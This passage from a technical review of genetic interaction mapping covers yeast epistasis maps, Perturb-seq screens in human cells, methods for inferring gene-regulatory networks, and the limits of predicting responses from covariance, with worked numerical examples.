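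Strains can have similar profiles because they share experimental errors, even if they don't share a function. Costanzo and colleagues removed 319 strains whose profiles resembled those of other strains screened in the same batch, because the resemblance probably reflected the conditions of the experiment more than the biology. The correlated variation that Blum and colleagues found among yeast cultures poses the same danger.

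The researchers checked the hierarchy against independent records of protein complexes, pathways, processes and locations in the cell. In a test shown in the supplementary figures, they reassigned clusters to different parents at random 1,000 times. Merged clusters shared known functions or locations more often in the real hierarchy than in the shuffled ones.

Costanzo and colleagues also used the profiles to predict the functions of little-known genes, a harder test because the answers were not already in a database. The essential gene YJR141W had a profile like those of genes that cut and finish the ends of messenger RNA. Its protein turned out to bind two members of the complex that does this work, and extracts from mutant cells cut and finished RNA less well in a test tube. They named the gene IPA1.

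Another prediction concerned six poorly understood genes with similar profiles. They interacted negatively with genes for making aromatic amino acids, which suggested that the six help the cell import these amino acids. In mutants lacking these genes, a transporter was in the wrong place and the cells took up less phenylalanine. These experiments support the predictions for two modules, but they don't show how many of the map's other predictions are correct.

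Interactions between complexes were also mainly of one sign more often than those between the broad processes that Michaut and colleagues studied. Among 6,899 pairs of non-essential complexes, 293 had mainly negative interactions and 130 had mainly positive ones, about 6% in total. The figure for processes was 0.27%, although the two analyses used different data and statistical tests. The single-sign rule therefore appears to be useful for some pairs of compact modules, but it does not appear to be a general law of how cells are organised.

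### The cost of testing every pair

A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of experiments needed to test them all. Yeast has about 6,000 genes and 18 million pairs, and a network with 10,000 neurons would need about 50 million joint interventions to cover every pair. Most of these experiments find no interaction. In the yeast map, the average gene interacted negatively with about 2% of the genes tested and positively with about 1%. A cheap, automatic measurement such as colony size makes such a search possible, but a map based on colony size shows only interactions that affect growth.

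### Choosing what to expect

Epistasis also depends on the neutral expectation, which the researcher has to choose. Mani, St. Onge and colleagues (2008), in *Defining genetic interaction*, compared several choices that geneticists had used. Suppose that two single mutants grow at 0.8 and 0.7 of the normal rate, and the double mutant at 0.6:

| Neutral expectation | Expected growth | e |
|---|---|---|
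| the slower single mutant (minimum) | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| W_xW_y (product) | 0.56 | +0.04 |
| W_x + W_y − 1 (additive) | 0.50 | +0.10 |

The same three measurements indicate a negative interaction under the minimum rule and a positive one under the other two. If either single mutant grows normally, all three rules give the same result, so the choice of rule matters most for genes whose loss slows growth.

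Mani and colleagues showed that this affects real maps. At the time, 52% of the 13,901 negative interactions in a major yeast database were supported only by studies that had used the minimum rule. In one comparison, growth measurements confirmed 53 of 63 weak interactions from an earlier study under the minimum rule but only 21 under the product rule. The minimum rule also misses the interaction between the two pathway steps in the first example, because it predicts exactly the observed growth of 0.70. Of 12 pairs that were neutral under the minimum rule but interacting under another rule, 10 shared a specific function.

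The argument for the product rule is that two random genes rarely have closely related functions, so a good neutral expectation should predict most double mutants correctly. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* (Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim, 2025) repeated the comparison on the large yeast dataset. For pairs whose healthier single mutant grew at 72% of the normal rate, the typical error was −0.8% for the product, −16.8% for the minimum and 9.8% for the additive rule. The product rule is therefore a good default for yeast growth, although individual pairs varied considerably around it.

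It may not be the right default for other measurements. *Condition-specific genetic interaction maps reveal crosstalk* describes an experiment that measured the level of a stress-response protein in yeast, where some deletions had additive effects and others multiplied the level. Someone who ablates pairs of components in a language model also has to choose between an additive and a multiplicative default, because effects that add in log-probability multiply in probability.

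### Direction and three-way backups

Similar profiles do not show which gene acts on which. Swapping x and y changes neither their e value nor the correlation between their profiles. In the pathway example, both single mutants and the double mutant grow at 0.70, so the data do not show which step comes first.

Finding the order requires single mutants that differ from each other. Suppose gene P normally switches off gene Q, and Q makes a pigment. Cells without P always make the pigment, and cells without Q never do. If cells missing both genes never make it, Q must act after P. *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data* uses this kind of comparison, looking for double mutants that match one of the single mutants but differ from normal cells.

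Double deletions also miss backups among three genes. If any one of three genes is enough to keep a cell healthy, every single and double mutant grows normally, all the e values are zero, and only the triple mutant reveals the backup. Costanzo and colleagues expect this problem with duplicated genes whose functions overlap. Testing every triple in yeast would take about 36 billion strains. *Highly Combinatorial Genetic Interaction Analysis Reveals a Multi-Drug Transporter Influence Network* cites an estimate that three-gene interactions outnumber two-gene ones by 100 to 1. Some traits depend on even larger combinations. Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014), in *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait*, traced an unusual colony shape to variants at five places in the yeast genome, and deleting a single gene at any of the five eliminated the shape.

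Measuring a three-way interaction raises a further problem, which Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025) analyse in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*. For two genes, it makes no difference to the sign whether one subtracts the expected growth from the observed growth or divides by it. For three genes it can. Suppose that three single mutants each grow at 0.8, and the three double mutants at 0.4. The usual subtraction formula adjusts the product of the single values for the pairwise interactions, and predicts

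0.8³ + 3 × (0.4 − 0.8²) × 0.8 = −0.064

for the triple mutant. Growth cannot be negative, so even a dead triple mutant would count as a positive interaction. The version based on ratios predicts 0.4³/0.8³ = 0.125. A triple mutant that grows at 0.1 therefore has a positive interaction by subtraction and a negative one by division. When Chitra and colleagues reanalysed 7,957 three-gene interactions reported in yeast, 12% of them changed sign.

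## Gene-silencing screens in human cells

In the yeast map, each double mutant gave only one number, so Costanzo and colleagues had to combine a gene's mutation with thousands of others to get its profile. Perturb-seq produces an equally long profile from a single perturbation by measuring the expression of thousands of genes in each cell.

The experimenter infects a mixed population of human cells with viruses, each of which carries guide RNAs for one gene. In the version called CRISPR interference, the guides lead a silencing protein to that gene, so the cell makes much less RNA from it. About a week later, the experimenter sequences the RNA of each cell separately to find out which guides the cell received and how active thousands of its genes are. Comparing the average cell that received a given guide with the average control cell gives one column of a response matrix.

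Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, reported the first such genome-scale screens. They silenced 9,866 genes in K562, a human leukaemia cell line, including nearly every gene active in those cells. They also ran smaller screens of essential genes in K562 and in RPE1, a non-cancerous line from the retina. Together the screens covered more than 2.5 million cells, with a median of over 100 cells per silenced gene. The perturbations were strong, with guides typically reducing the target gene's activity by about 85% in K562.

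For 2,987 of 9,608 genes (31%), silencing the gene detectably changed the overall pattern of gene activity, compared with 1.9% of the control guides. For 771 genes, silencing changed gene activity but had a negligible effect on growth, so measuring colony size would not have revealed them.

About 7.5% of the perturbations also silenced a neighbouring gene. To save money, Replogle and colleagues used only one guide construct for most genes, so they could not compare two perturbations of the same gene, the check that exposed the error in the MEK–ERK experiment.

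### Grouping genes by their responses

Replogle and colleagues compared the columns of the 1,973 genes whose silencing had strong effects, using the correlation coefficient, which ignores the overall size of a response. They checked the result against CORUM, a database of known protein complexes. Pairs of genes from the same complex had a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for all pairs. They also clustered the genes without using the database and got 64 groups, many of which matched a recognisable task such as splicing, protein breakdown or copying DNA.

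The rows of a response matrix can also be grouped. Genes with similar columns have similar effects when silenced, and genes with similar rows respond alike when other genes are silenced. Yao, Binan and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable genetic screening for regulatory circuits using compressed Perturb-seq*, call the column groups co-functional and the row groups co-regulated.

They used this structure to make screens cheaper. If most perturbations affect only a few groups of co-regulated genes, the table contains far fewer independent numbers than entries, so an experimenter can measure random mixtures of perturbations and separate their effects afterwards. Such mixtures would save much less without modules. In a screen of 598 genes in human immune cells, they loaded several cells into each droplet instead of one, which cut the cost about eightfold. A second version put several guides into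 one cell and cut the cost about threefold, but it assumes that the guides' effects mostly add up on a logarithmic scale.

Replogle and colleagues also tested predictions based on the groups. They picked ten poorly understood genes whose responses resembled those of genes for the large or small part of the ribosome, the machine that makes proteins. For nine of the ten, silencing the gene disturbed the balance between the two parts' RNA, and the affected part was the one predicted from the clustering.

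### C7orf26 and the Integrator complex

Integrator is a complex in the cell nucleus that helps to make small nuclear RNAs, which the cell needs for splicing. Replogle and colleagues found that its 14 core members split into several groups according to how cells responded when each was silenced. This surprised them, because silencing different members of a complex usually produces similar responses. One group contained subunits 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8, which form the structural shoulder and backbone of the complex. Another contained subunits 3, 4, 9 and 11, which cut RNA. A third contained subunits 10, 13 and 14, together with a gene of unknown function called C7orf26.

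Several experiments supported the new assignment. When Replogle and colleagues silenced C7orf26, the protein INTS10 became unstable. When they pulled INTS10 out of cell extracts, C7orf26 came with it, along with INTS13 and INTS14. They also made cells produce large amounts of all four proteins and purified them as a single stable complex. These tests measured physical binding and protein stability, so an artefact in the gene-activity data could not explain their results.

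Replogle and colleagues then tested whether this module has a different function from the rest of Integrator. Silencing the cutting subunits or the backbone made cells keep transcribing past the point where small nuclear RNAs should end, but silencing INTS10, INTS13 or C7orf26 did not. They concluded that the four proteins form a separate module and proposed renaming C7orf26 to INTS15. The grouping had shown that the proteins belong together, but neither it nor a direct comparison of the affected genes showed what they do.

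Proteins whose loss causes similar responses do not always belong to the same complex. The cutting subunits clustered with splicing regulators, probably because losing either disrupts splicing.

### From total effects to direct links

Each column of the K562 table contains total effects. *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data sheds light on the regulatory network* (Brown, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduces inverse sparse regression (inspre), a method for calculating the direct links among hundreds of genes.

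inspre first puts all the perturbations on the same scale. For each pair of genes, it divides the change in gene i after silencing gene j by the change in gene j. If silencing j lowers j by 2 units and i by 0.5, the total effect of j on i is 0.25. Cells receive guides at random, so hidden common causes of i and j do not bias the estimate.

Call the resulting table R. Without noise, the matrix of direct effects would follow from the formula of modular response analysis:

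B = I − [diag(R⁻¹)]⁻¹R⁻¹.

The three-part loop from the first section shows why the inverse is useful. Its table of total effects has no zeros, but the inverse of that table, after scaling as above, has three:

| Inverse of R | part 1 | part 2 | part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| part 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.42 |
| part 2 | −0.42 | 0.83 | 0 |
| part 3 | 0 | −0.67 | 0.83 |

The zeros are exactly where there is no direct link, and the formula gives back the original links of 0.5, 0.8 and −0.5. In general, B is sparse whenever the inverse of R is sparse.

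With real data, the inverse has no zeros, and calculating it can greatly magnify measurement errors. The second step of inspre therefore looks for a different table U that is close to the measured one but has a sparse inverse V. It minimises

½ Σᵢⱼ [Wᵢⱼ(Rᵢⱼ − Uᵢⱼ)]² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ |Vᵢⱼ|, subject to VU = I.

The first sum penalises changes to the measurements, and the weights W make the penalty smaller for uncertain ones. The second sum penalises links. If λ is zero, U equals R and V is its ordinary inverse. If λ is very large, V is the identity matrix and the network has no links.

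In the chain from the first section, part 1 acts on part 2 and part 2 acts on part 3. The noisy measurements of the total effects were 0.46 for 1 on 2, 0.76 for 2 on 3, and 0.44 for 1 on 3, which implied a false direct link of 0.09 from 1 to 3. Changing the three values to 0.50, 0.78 and 0.39 removes this link, because 0.50 × 0.78 = 0.39. Each value moves by at most about 0.05, and all three are now closer to the truth. This calculation ignores that the penalty would also shrink the two remaining links a little. If the direct link of 0.09 had been real, the same procedure could have deleted it.

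The last step substitutes V for R⁻¹ in the formula for B. Inspre does not require the genes to have an order. R contains both the effect of i on j and the effect of j on i, so inspre can recover loops. Brown and colleagues require the spectral radius of B to be below one, but note that the approximate inverse may violate this condition.

They tested inspre on simulated networks of 50 nodes, with 100 perturbed samples per node, in 64 settings that varied features such as loops, hidden common causes and the strength of the perturbations. On networks with loops and hidden common causes, it beat six other methods by a large margin. It also had the highest average precision on networks with neither, although most of the other methods had been designed for that case. It ran in seconds, while comparable methods took up to ten hours. When both the links and the perturbations were weak, it missed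 many links, though those it reported were usually right. All the simulated data came from the linear model that inspre assumes, so these results provide little evidence about how well it works when regulation is non-linear.

### A network of 788 genes

Brown and colleagues applied inspre to the 788 genes in the K562 essential-gene screen that had effective guides and at least 50 cells each. They found 131,155 significant total effects, about 21% of all ordered pairs. The inferred network has 10,423 direct links, or 1.68% of the pairs.

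Most total effects in this network travel along many routes. For pairs of genes with a significant total effect, the shortest route accounted for a median of 11% of the effect the network implied. For 4,183 pairs it accounted for more than 100%, which means other routes partly cancelled it.

The researchers hoped to find genes that control particular kinds of blood cell. Genetic studies had linked some of the 788 genes to traits of red cells, white cells or platelets. Genes linked to the same kind of cell were slightly closer together in the network, with an average path of 2.81 links among white-cell genes, compared with 2.93 between white-cell and platelet genes. But no gene had a significantly larger effect on one category than on the others. Taken at face value, this means that silencing almost any of these genes has broad effects that aren't confined to one pathway.

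Brown and colleagues list several reasons for caution. K562 is a cancer line, and its wiring may differ from that of healthy blood cells. Strongly silencing a gene may change the cell's state and therefore its network. They also had to leave out many genes that the screen measured too poorly, and including them might have revealed more specific effects. As in the kinase cascade, a link that looks direct may pass through an omitted gene. inspre also cannot use genes that nobody has perturbed.

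Although inspre allows loops, Brown and colleagues ran it on the K562 data with an approximate constraint against them because the calculation converged better. The constraint fixes the diagonal entries of U and V at one. In the loop above, feedback makes the diagonal entries of the inverse 0.83, so the constraint would have ruled out the correct answer. The K562 network is therefore poor evidence about feedback between genes.

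The other choice is λ, which controls the number of links. Choosing it by prediction error alone left the model underfitted, so Brown and colleagues also considered how often each link reappeared when they reran the calculation on different parts of the data. Another reasonable value would have given a different number of links.

The network is also only the best fit, and others may fit almost as well. Han, Vo and Brown (2025), in *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data*, start from the same kind of table but calculate a probability for each link, assuming no loops. They used 521 genes that both K562 screens had measured well, and report that these probabilities were a robust guide across both. This is a useful test of whether a link is reproducible, but an indirect effect mistaken for a direct link could be just as reproducible.

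### Scoring links without an answer key

Nobody has a complete list of the links between genes in a human cell, as a programmer does for a simulation, and holding all the other genes fixed to test a link is not feasible. Databases of known interactions cover well-studied genes better than others, and a link found in one type of cell may not exist in another. A predicted link that is missing from a database may therefore be an error or a real link that was not known before.

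*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) introduces a public benchmark that works around this problem. It uses Replogle and colleagues' data on 622 silenced genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1, with about 163,000 cells from each line. In the first round, methods that used the perturbed cells did no better than methods that used only unperturbed cells, although theory and simulations both suggest that using perturbed cells should help.

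A public contest then produced better methods. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*, scored old and new methods in three ways. The average shift measures how much silencing the first gene of a predicted link changes the distribution of the second gene's activity (technically, the mean Wasserstein distance). The false omission rate considers pairs with no predicted path between them, and gives the share in which silencing the first gene nevertheless affects the second. The F1 score compares the links with databases, combining precision (the share of predicted links that the database contains) with recall (the share of the database's links that the method finds). The results for K562 include:

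| Method | Uses perturbed cells | Average shift (higher is better) | False omission rate (lower is better) | F1 score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Difference, top 5,000 links | yes | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Guanlab, top 5,000 links | yes | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GRNBoost | no | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| GIES | yes | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| GES | no | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

GES searches for the network that best explains the unperturbed cells. GIES extends the search to perturbed cells but performs almost no better. The top two contest entries do much better on the average shift, and Chevalley and colleagues recommend both entries as defaults.

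But Mean Difference ranks pairs by how much silencing the first gene changes the average activity of the second, and reports the top pairs, which are the largest entries of the response matrix. It does not try to separate direct links from indirect ones. The average shift also measures total effects, using cells that the benchmark held back, so a method that picks large total effects is bound to score well.

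An invented example shows how little these measures penalise listing an indirect effect as a direct link. Suppose that A acts on B and B on C, each with strength 0.8, and that D acts on E with strength 0.2. If silencing a gene shifts the activity of other genes by these amounts, the correct network of three links has an average shift of 0.60 and a false omission rate of zero. Adding a false direct link from A to C, whose total effect is 0.64, raises the average shift to 0.61 and leaves the false omission rate at zero. Listing only the three largest total effects omits the link from D to E but raises the average shift to 0.75. The false omission rate then rises above zero because of the missing link, but neither measure counts the false link from A to C as an error.

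The database score has a different weakness, because its databases generally don't record which gene regulates which. CORUM lists the members of protein complexes, and STRING, which the benchmark also uses, lists proteins that bind each other or have related functions. A high F1 score may therefore mean that a method has found related genes rather than the regulatory links between them.

Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, used both simulations with known answers and real data. They scored the simulated networks with F0.5, a variant of F1 that weights precision more heavily. With ten genes and no measurement noise, the two best methods, AVICI and DCDI, scored 0.92 and 0.90. Mean Difference scored 0.80, and GRNBoost2, which does not use information about which gene was perturbed, scored 0.53.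 As expected, Mean Difference's errors included indirect effects, while GRNBoost2 often reversed the direction of a link.

The more sophisticated methods lost this advantage under realistic conditions. With 40 genes and noise like that of single-cell sequencing, Mean Difference did best, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.62. DCDI did not finish within 48 hours on networks of more than 50 genes. Mean Difference can therefore be the most accurate method when the true links are known, so its success in CausalBench is not only an effect of the scoring.

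For real data, Sprengel and Velten used a screen of melanoma cells with 221 perturbed genes. They compared the inferred networks by dividing the number of links that two networks share by the number that appear in either. For a chosen set of 40 genes, the highest overlap was 0.28, between two versions of the same method. For all 221 genes, the highest overlap was below 0.05. The networks differ partly because the methods report different numbers of links, but with so little overlap, most of them must be far from the true network. Neither this comparison nor CausalBench included inspre.

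Lorch, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling*, took another approach. They trained a neural network to describe how the activity of each gene drives changes in the others, allowing for loops and treating measurement noise separately. Because the trained model is hard to read, they summarise it with a matrix A of direct effects. For each perturbation, the model gives the initial push on every gene and the change in every gene once the cell has settled. If the columns of P hold the pushes and those of L the settled changes, then in a linear system at a steady state

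AL = −P.

This equation has the same form as rR = −D from modular response analysis, except that the pushes come from the trained model. With enough different perturbations, the equation determines A.

On simulated linear systems without measurement noise, in which every gene had been perturbed, the median area under the ROC curve was between 0.74 and 0.84 for networks with a few dominant regulators, and between 0.93 and 0.98 for networks with randomly placed links. For 1,000 genes from the K562 screen, Lorch and colleagues tested whether silencing the first gene of each predicted link significantly changed the second. It did for 66% of the 50 strongest links, compared with about 14% of all pairs. The strongest predictions for genes whose perturbations they had withheld from training also passed this test more often than chance.

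About a third of the strongest predictions failed this test. This counts against them because a direct link should normally pass, although a noisy measurement or an opposing effect through another route could explain some failures. An indirect effect would also pass, so the test can expose some false links but cannot show that the remaining ones are direct. Mean Difference would pass almost automatically because it selects pairs with large measured changes.

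### Why the groups are firmer than the links

The groups in the K562 data are better established than the links, partly because the calculation is simpler. Comparing two columns uses thousands of measured genes, so an error in any one of them matters little. The estimate of a direct link is much more sensitive to such errors, as the noisy three-part chain showed.

Tests that did not depend on gene activity, such as the purification of C7orf26 with its three partners, have also supported the groups. Brown and colleagues report no laboratory tests of individual links. A convincing test would have to show that silencing the first gene in a link still affects the second when the experimenter holds a suspected intermediate gene at a constant level.

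A group found in one cell type may still not hold in another. Replogle and colleagues measured how well the pattern of similarities between silenced genes agreed across their screens, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The two K562 screens, taken six and eight days after infection, scored 0.82, but K562 and RPE1 scored only 0.37. Some of that difference may be noise.

The groups also depend on what the experimenter measures. Mitochondria, the compartments that supply most of a cell's energy, have their own small genome with 13 protein-coding genes. Silencing genes for different mitochondrial complexes caused much the same stress response in the nuclear genes. A classifier that used only nuclear genes identified the disrupted complex 25% of the time. Using only the 13 genes in the mitochondrial genome raised this to 64%, and clustering on them separated complexes that the much larger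 set of nuclear genes had left mixed.

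## Predicting responses from the fluctuations of undisturbed cells

The experiments so far all disturbed the system on purpose. But genetically identical cells in one dish also differ by chance, and genes that influence each other tend to vary together. *Fluctuation structure predicts genome-wide perturbation outcomes* (Kuznets-Speck, Schwartz and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation to model what happens when an experimenter silences or activates a gene. Its method, CIPHER, relies on linear response theory, which physicists use to predict how a system will respond to a small force from how it fluctuates without one. If this worked for cells in general, a biologist could estimate a response matrix without running a perturbation screen.

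### The covariance formula

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of gene activity in undisturbed cells. Its entry Σᵢⱼ is positive if genes i and j tend to be high in the same cells. The central formula is

ΔX = Σu,

where ΔX lists the change in every gene's average activity and u lists the pushes on the genes. A push on gene j alone should therefore change all the genes in proportion to column j of Σ.

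The derivation assumes that a push makes some cell states more common and others rarer in a particular way. If p₀(x) is the probability of state x in undisturbed cells, the probability after the push is

pᵤ(x) = p₀(x)e^(u·x)/Z(u),

where Z(u) makes the probabilities add up to one. Differentiating log Z(u) with respect to uᵢ gives the average of xᵢ. Differentiating again with respect to uⱼ gives the covariance of xᵢ and xⱼ, so a small push moves the averages by Σu. A similar formula applies to neural networks when a shift in the training data tilts a distribution in this way by construction, but for cells the tilt is an assumption.

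The assumption is reasonable for a single gene. Suppose a cell makes a gene's product at a constant rate and each molecule decays at rate γ. Extra production u raises the average by u/γ, and noise of strength D produces a variance of D/γ. The response therefore equals the variance times u/D, so for a given u and D, a gene that fluctuates more also responds more. *Fluctuation-Dissipation* (2008) describes an experimental test of such a one-variable relation in *E. coli* under artificial selection.

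### What CIPHER predicts and what it fits

Kuznets-Speck and colleagues applied CIPHER to 11 datasets, ten from sequencing and one from imaging. The sequencing datasets contain 4,234 perturbations and about 1.3 million cells.

For each perturbation, they set every element of u to zero except the one for the targeted gene. They did not measure that element, which represents the strength of the push. Instead, they chose the value that best fits the observed response:

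uᵢ = (Σᵢ · ΔX)/(Σᵢ · Σᵢ),

where Σᵢ is column i of Σ. The undisturbed cells therefore supply the pattern of the response across genes, while the perturbed cells supply its size and sign. To predict a response before running the experiment, a biologist would need a separate estimate of the strength.

They scored the fit with R², which in its usual form is

R² = 1 − |ΔX − Σu|²/|ΔX|².

A perfect fit scores 1, and predicting no change scores 0. The score covers only genes whose measured activity changed. CIPHER cannot score below zero, because its fitted strength can always be zero. This gives it an advantage in the comparison with three other methods, all of which scored below zero on some perturbations.

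To test whether the covariances matter, Kuznets-Speck and colleagues shuffled each gene's counts among the undisturbed cells. This preserves each gene's average and variance but removes its covariances with other genes. Performance fell 11-fold, so the fitted strength alone does not explain CIPHER's scores.

The covariances also transferred between studies. When the researchers modelled one neuron dataset using covariances from other neuron datasets, the results correlated well with those obtained using its own covariances (R² = 0.73). Covariances from other cell types usually did much worse, though still better than shuffled ones. The neuron data came from two papers with the same first author, so similar laboratory procedures may have contributed to the agreement.

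They also modelled cells in which two genes had been perturbed. Fitting both strengths to the double response usually worked better than adding the two single-gene solutions, and they interpret this improvement as a sign of epistasis. But the formula is linear, so for fixed strengths the two responses add up. Some of the improvement may come from refitting the strengths.

### A link that runs one way

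A covariance matrix is symmetric, meaning that Σᵢⱼ always equals Σⱼᵢ, but regulation often isn't. Suppose that gene 1 activates gene 2, that both products decay at rate 1, and that nothing runs back from gene 2 to gene 1. Small deviations from the steady state then follow

dx/dt = Ax + noise, with A = [[−1, 0], [1, −1]].

Each pair of inner brackets encloses one row of the matrix. Both genes receive independent noise of equal strength, scaled so that gene 1 has a variance of 1.

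A constant push u moves the steady state by −A⁻¹u, so the true response matrix is [[1, 0], [1, 1]]. The covariance follows from the Lyapunov equation, which balances the spread that noise adds against the spread that decay removes:

AΣ + ΣAᵀ = −2I.

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The solution is Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]], which differs from the true response matrix:

| | Change in genes 1 and 2 after a push on gene 1 | Change in genes 1 and 2 after a push on gene 2 |
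|---|---|---|
| true response | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| covariance formula, strength 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| covariance formula, fitted strength | 1.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.9 |
| R² with fitted strength | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Pushing gene 2 leaves gene 1 unchanged, but the formula predicts a change of 0.5. Fitting the strength reduces this false effect only to 0.3. Yet R² is 0.90, so the method can reach a high R² without finding the direction of a link.

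The error cannot be detected from the covariances, because another network produces the same ones. If the two genes activate each other with strength 0.4, and their products decay at rates 1.2 and 0.8, the same noise gives Σ = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]]. In that network the covariance formula is correct, and pushing gene 2 raises gene 1 by 0.5. A single push on gene 2 would therefore distinguish the two networks. *An Exact Model of Fluctuations in Gene Expression* obtains a gene network from its covariances in closed form only in a special case.

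Negative feedback can make the formula miss the effects of genes on each other. Suppose that gene 1 activates gene 2 with strength 1 and gene 2 inhibits gene 1 with the same strength. With the same decay and noise as in the one-way example, the covariance between the genes is exactly zero, so the formula predicts that pushing one gene never affects the other. But a unit push on gene 1 raises gene 2 by 0.5, and a unit push on gene 2 lowers gene 1 by 0.5. Loops do not always cause this problem, as the network with mutual activation shows.

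Aslyamov, Ptaszyński and Esposito (2025), in *Macroscopic fluctuation-response theory and its use for gene regulatory networks*, explain that the relation requires detailed balance, a condition in which every change is as frequent as its reverse, so a recording of the fluctuations would look the same played backwards. Even then, using the formula requires knowing the strength of the noise acting on each gene. For other steady states, they write, no relation between the static response and the covariance is known. Living cells constantly consume energy, so there is no general reason to expect detailed balance in them.

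Measurements over time can make up for the missing information. Aslyamov and colleagues show how to calculate A from the final responses to a set of pushes and the initial speed of each response. *Dynamical Fluctuation-Response Relations* (2026) discusses a formula that still expresses the response as a covariance, but with a quantity that adds up, over time, the difference between the system's random changes and their expected rate. The sequencing behind most of CIPHER's data destroys each cell, so it gives a single snapshot of the cell rather than the time course such formulas require.

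### Why the formula can still fit well

Kuznets-Speck and colleagues argue that the formula can work without detailed balance if the cell has a dominant soft mode, a pattern of change across many genes that the cell resists only weakly. A push on any gene and random noise both move the cell mainly along this pattern, represented by a vector p, so the response and the columns of Σ are all approximately multiples of p.

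The distance the cell moves depends on a different vector, q, whose entries measure how strongly a push on each gene excites the mode. An upstream regulator can have a large entry in q and a small one in p. The covariances give p but not q, and CIPHER compensates by fitting the strength. If a single mode dominated completely, every perturbation would produce the same pattern, and the formula could fit all the responses without any information about which gene regulates which.

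The data partly fit this explanation. Kuznets-Speck and colleagues divided each response among the principal components of Σ, which are independent patterns of variation. They then calculated the response's participation ratio, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. A response spread equally over three patterns has a ratio of 3. The average ratio was 3.07, which is small compared with the number of genes. Datasets with lower ratios had higher R² scores, and in the best-fitted dataset most responses followed a single pattern.

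Although the average is about three, different responses may use different patterns, and the cell may have more than three modules. Each pattern involves many genes, and those that contribute most often take part in processes such as making proteins and maintaining the cell's general condition.

These broad patterns can coexist with the much finer groups that Replogle and colleagues found in K562 cells. A few broad patterns may account for most of the total change, while smaller differences distinguish one protein complex from another.

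### Technical variation

Kuznets-Speck and colleagues used raw RNA counts, which depend partly on how much of a cell's RNA the experimenter captures. If one cell yields 20% more RNA than another, all its counts tend to be higher, and this creates covariances between unrelated genes.

Suppose that 1,000 genes have no effect on one another. Each has an average count of 100, and the amount of captured RNA varies by 20% between cells. Together with counting error, this gives each gene a variance of 500 and each pair a covariance of 400. Now suppose that a knockdown lowers its target by 85 counts and, because the perturbed cells yield less RNA, lowers every other gene by 10. In this invented example, the covariance formula scores 0.95 before shuffling and 0.07 afterwards. The score drops 14-fold even though no gene regulates another, so the shuffling test cannot separate biological from technical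 covariances.

A better control corrects for these differences before calculating Σ. For the K562 data, Han and colleagues adjusted each cell for its total count, removed differences associated with the cell cycle, and standardised each gene against the control cells from the same batch. If CIPHER's dominant patterns disappeared after correcting for total count and batch, they would probably be technical. But correcting for total count could also remove a real change, since some perturbations may reduce how much RNA a cell makes.

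### Growth and stress

A dominant pattern can also be biological but provide little information about wiring. *Cell cycle population effects in perturbation studies* (O'Duibhir, Lijnzaad and colleagues, 2014) examined 700 yeast strains, each missing one gene and showing a clear change in gene activity. One pattern accounted for 24% of the variation in the data. It appeared in strains lacking functionally unrelated genes and was stronger in slower-growing strains.

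They traced most of this pattern to a change in the mix of cells. Slow-growing cultures contained more cells in G1, the phase before a cell copies its DNA. The slow-growth pattern closely resembles the response to heat shock. A weighted mixture of measurements from different phases of the normal cell cycle reproduced the heat-shock response with a correlation of 0.88. Flow cytometry, which measures the DNA in individual cells, confirmed the shift in both heat-shocked cultures and deletion strains. Normal yeast grown in medium taken from slow-growing strains did not show the pattern, so used-up nutrients were not the cause.

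Human cells can show the same effect. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, found that 46% of perturbed RPE1 cells were in G1, compared with 25% of control cells. If a gene has 10 RNA molecules per cell in G1 and 20 in the other phases, this shift lowers its average from 17.5 to 15.4 without changing its activity within any phase. Such genes also covary in the undisturbed culture because its cells are in different phases, so the covariance formula could fit the change well.

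To test for this, a researcher can compare perturbed and control cells in the same phase. When Viñas Torné and colleagues roughly matched the phases in the RPE1 data, the scores of methods for predicting responses fell significantly. O'Duibhir and colleagues instead removed the slow-growth pattern from their data, which made direct targets easier to identify. But they note that slow growth is an effect of the deletion and can help group similar strains, so removing it is not always appropriate. Researchers can avoid having to decide whether to remove it by disabling a protein quickly, before growth has time to change.

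### Organisation and gene-specific effects

In *Soft Modes as a Predictive Framework for Low Dimensional Biological Systems*, Russo, Husain and Murugan (2024) argue that soft modes reflect real organisation and explain why many biological systems vary in only a few ways. Their theory predicts, among other things, that environmental changes and mutations should move a system in similar directions. The yeast data fit this prediction, since heat shock and gene deletions produce nearly the same pattern, but most of that pattern comes from the changed mix of cells. A stronger test would be to look for the shared direction within cells of a single phase.

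Even a genuine soft mode need not correspond to a functional module. *Simple biological controllers drive the evolution of soft modes* proposes that simple feedback controllers can use a soft mode pointing in any direction, even if the mode has no function.

Another control tests whether a model's predictions depend on which gene was perturbed. Viñas Torné and colleagues found that predicting the average perturbed cell for every unseen single-gene perturbation matched or beat more complex methods on most of the standard scores. When they measured each response relative to the average perturbed cell instead of the control cells, all the methods scored much lower. For CIPHER, the equivalent test would fit each response with another gene's column from the real covariance matrix. If the wrong columns fitted almost as well, the formula would be describing a response shared across perturbations.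 Kuznets-Speck and colleagues tried random genes only with the shuffled matrix.

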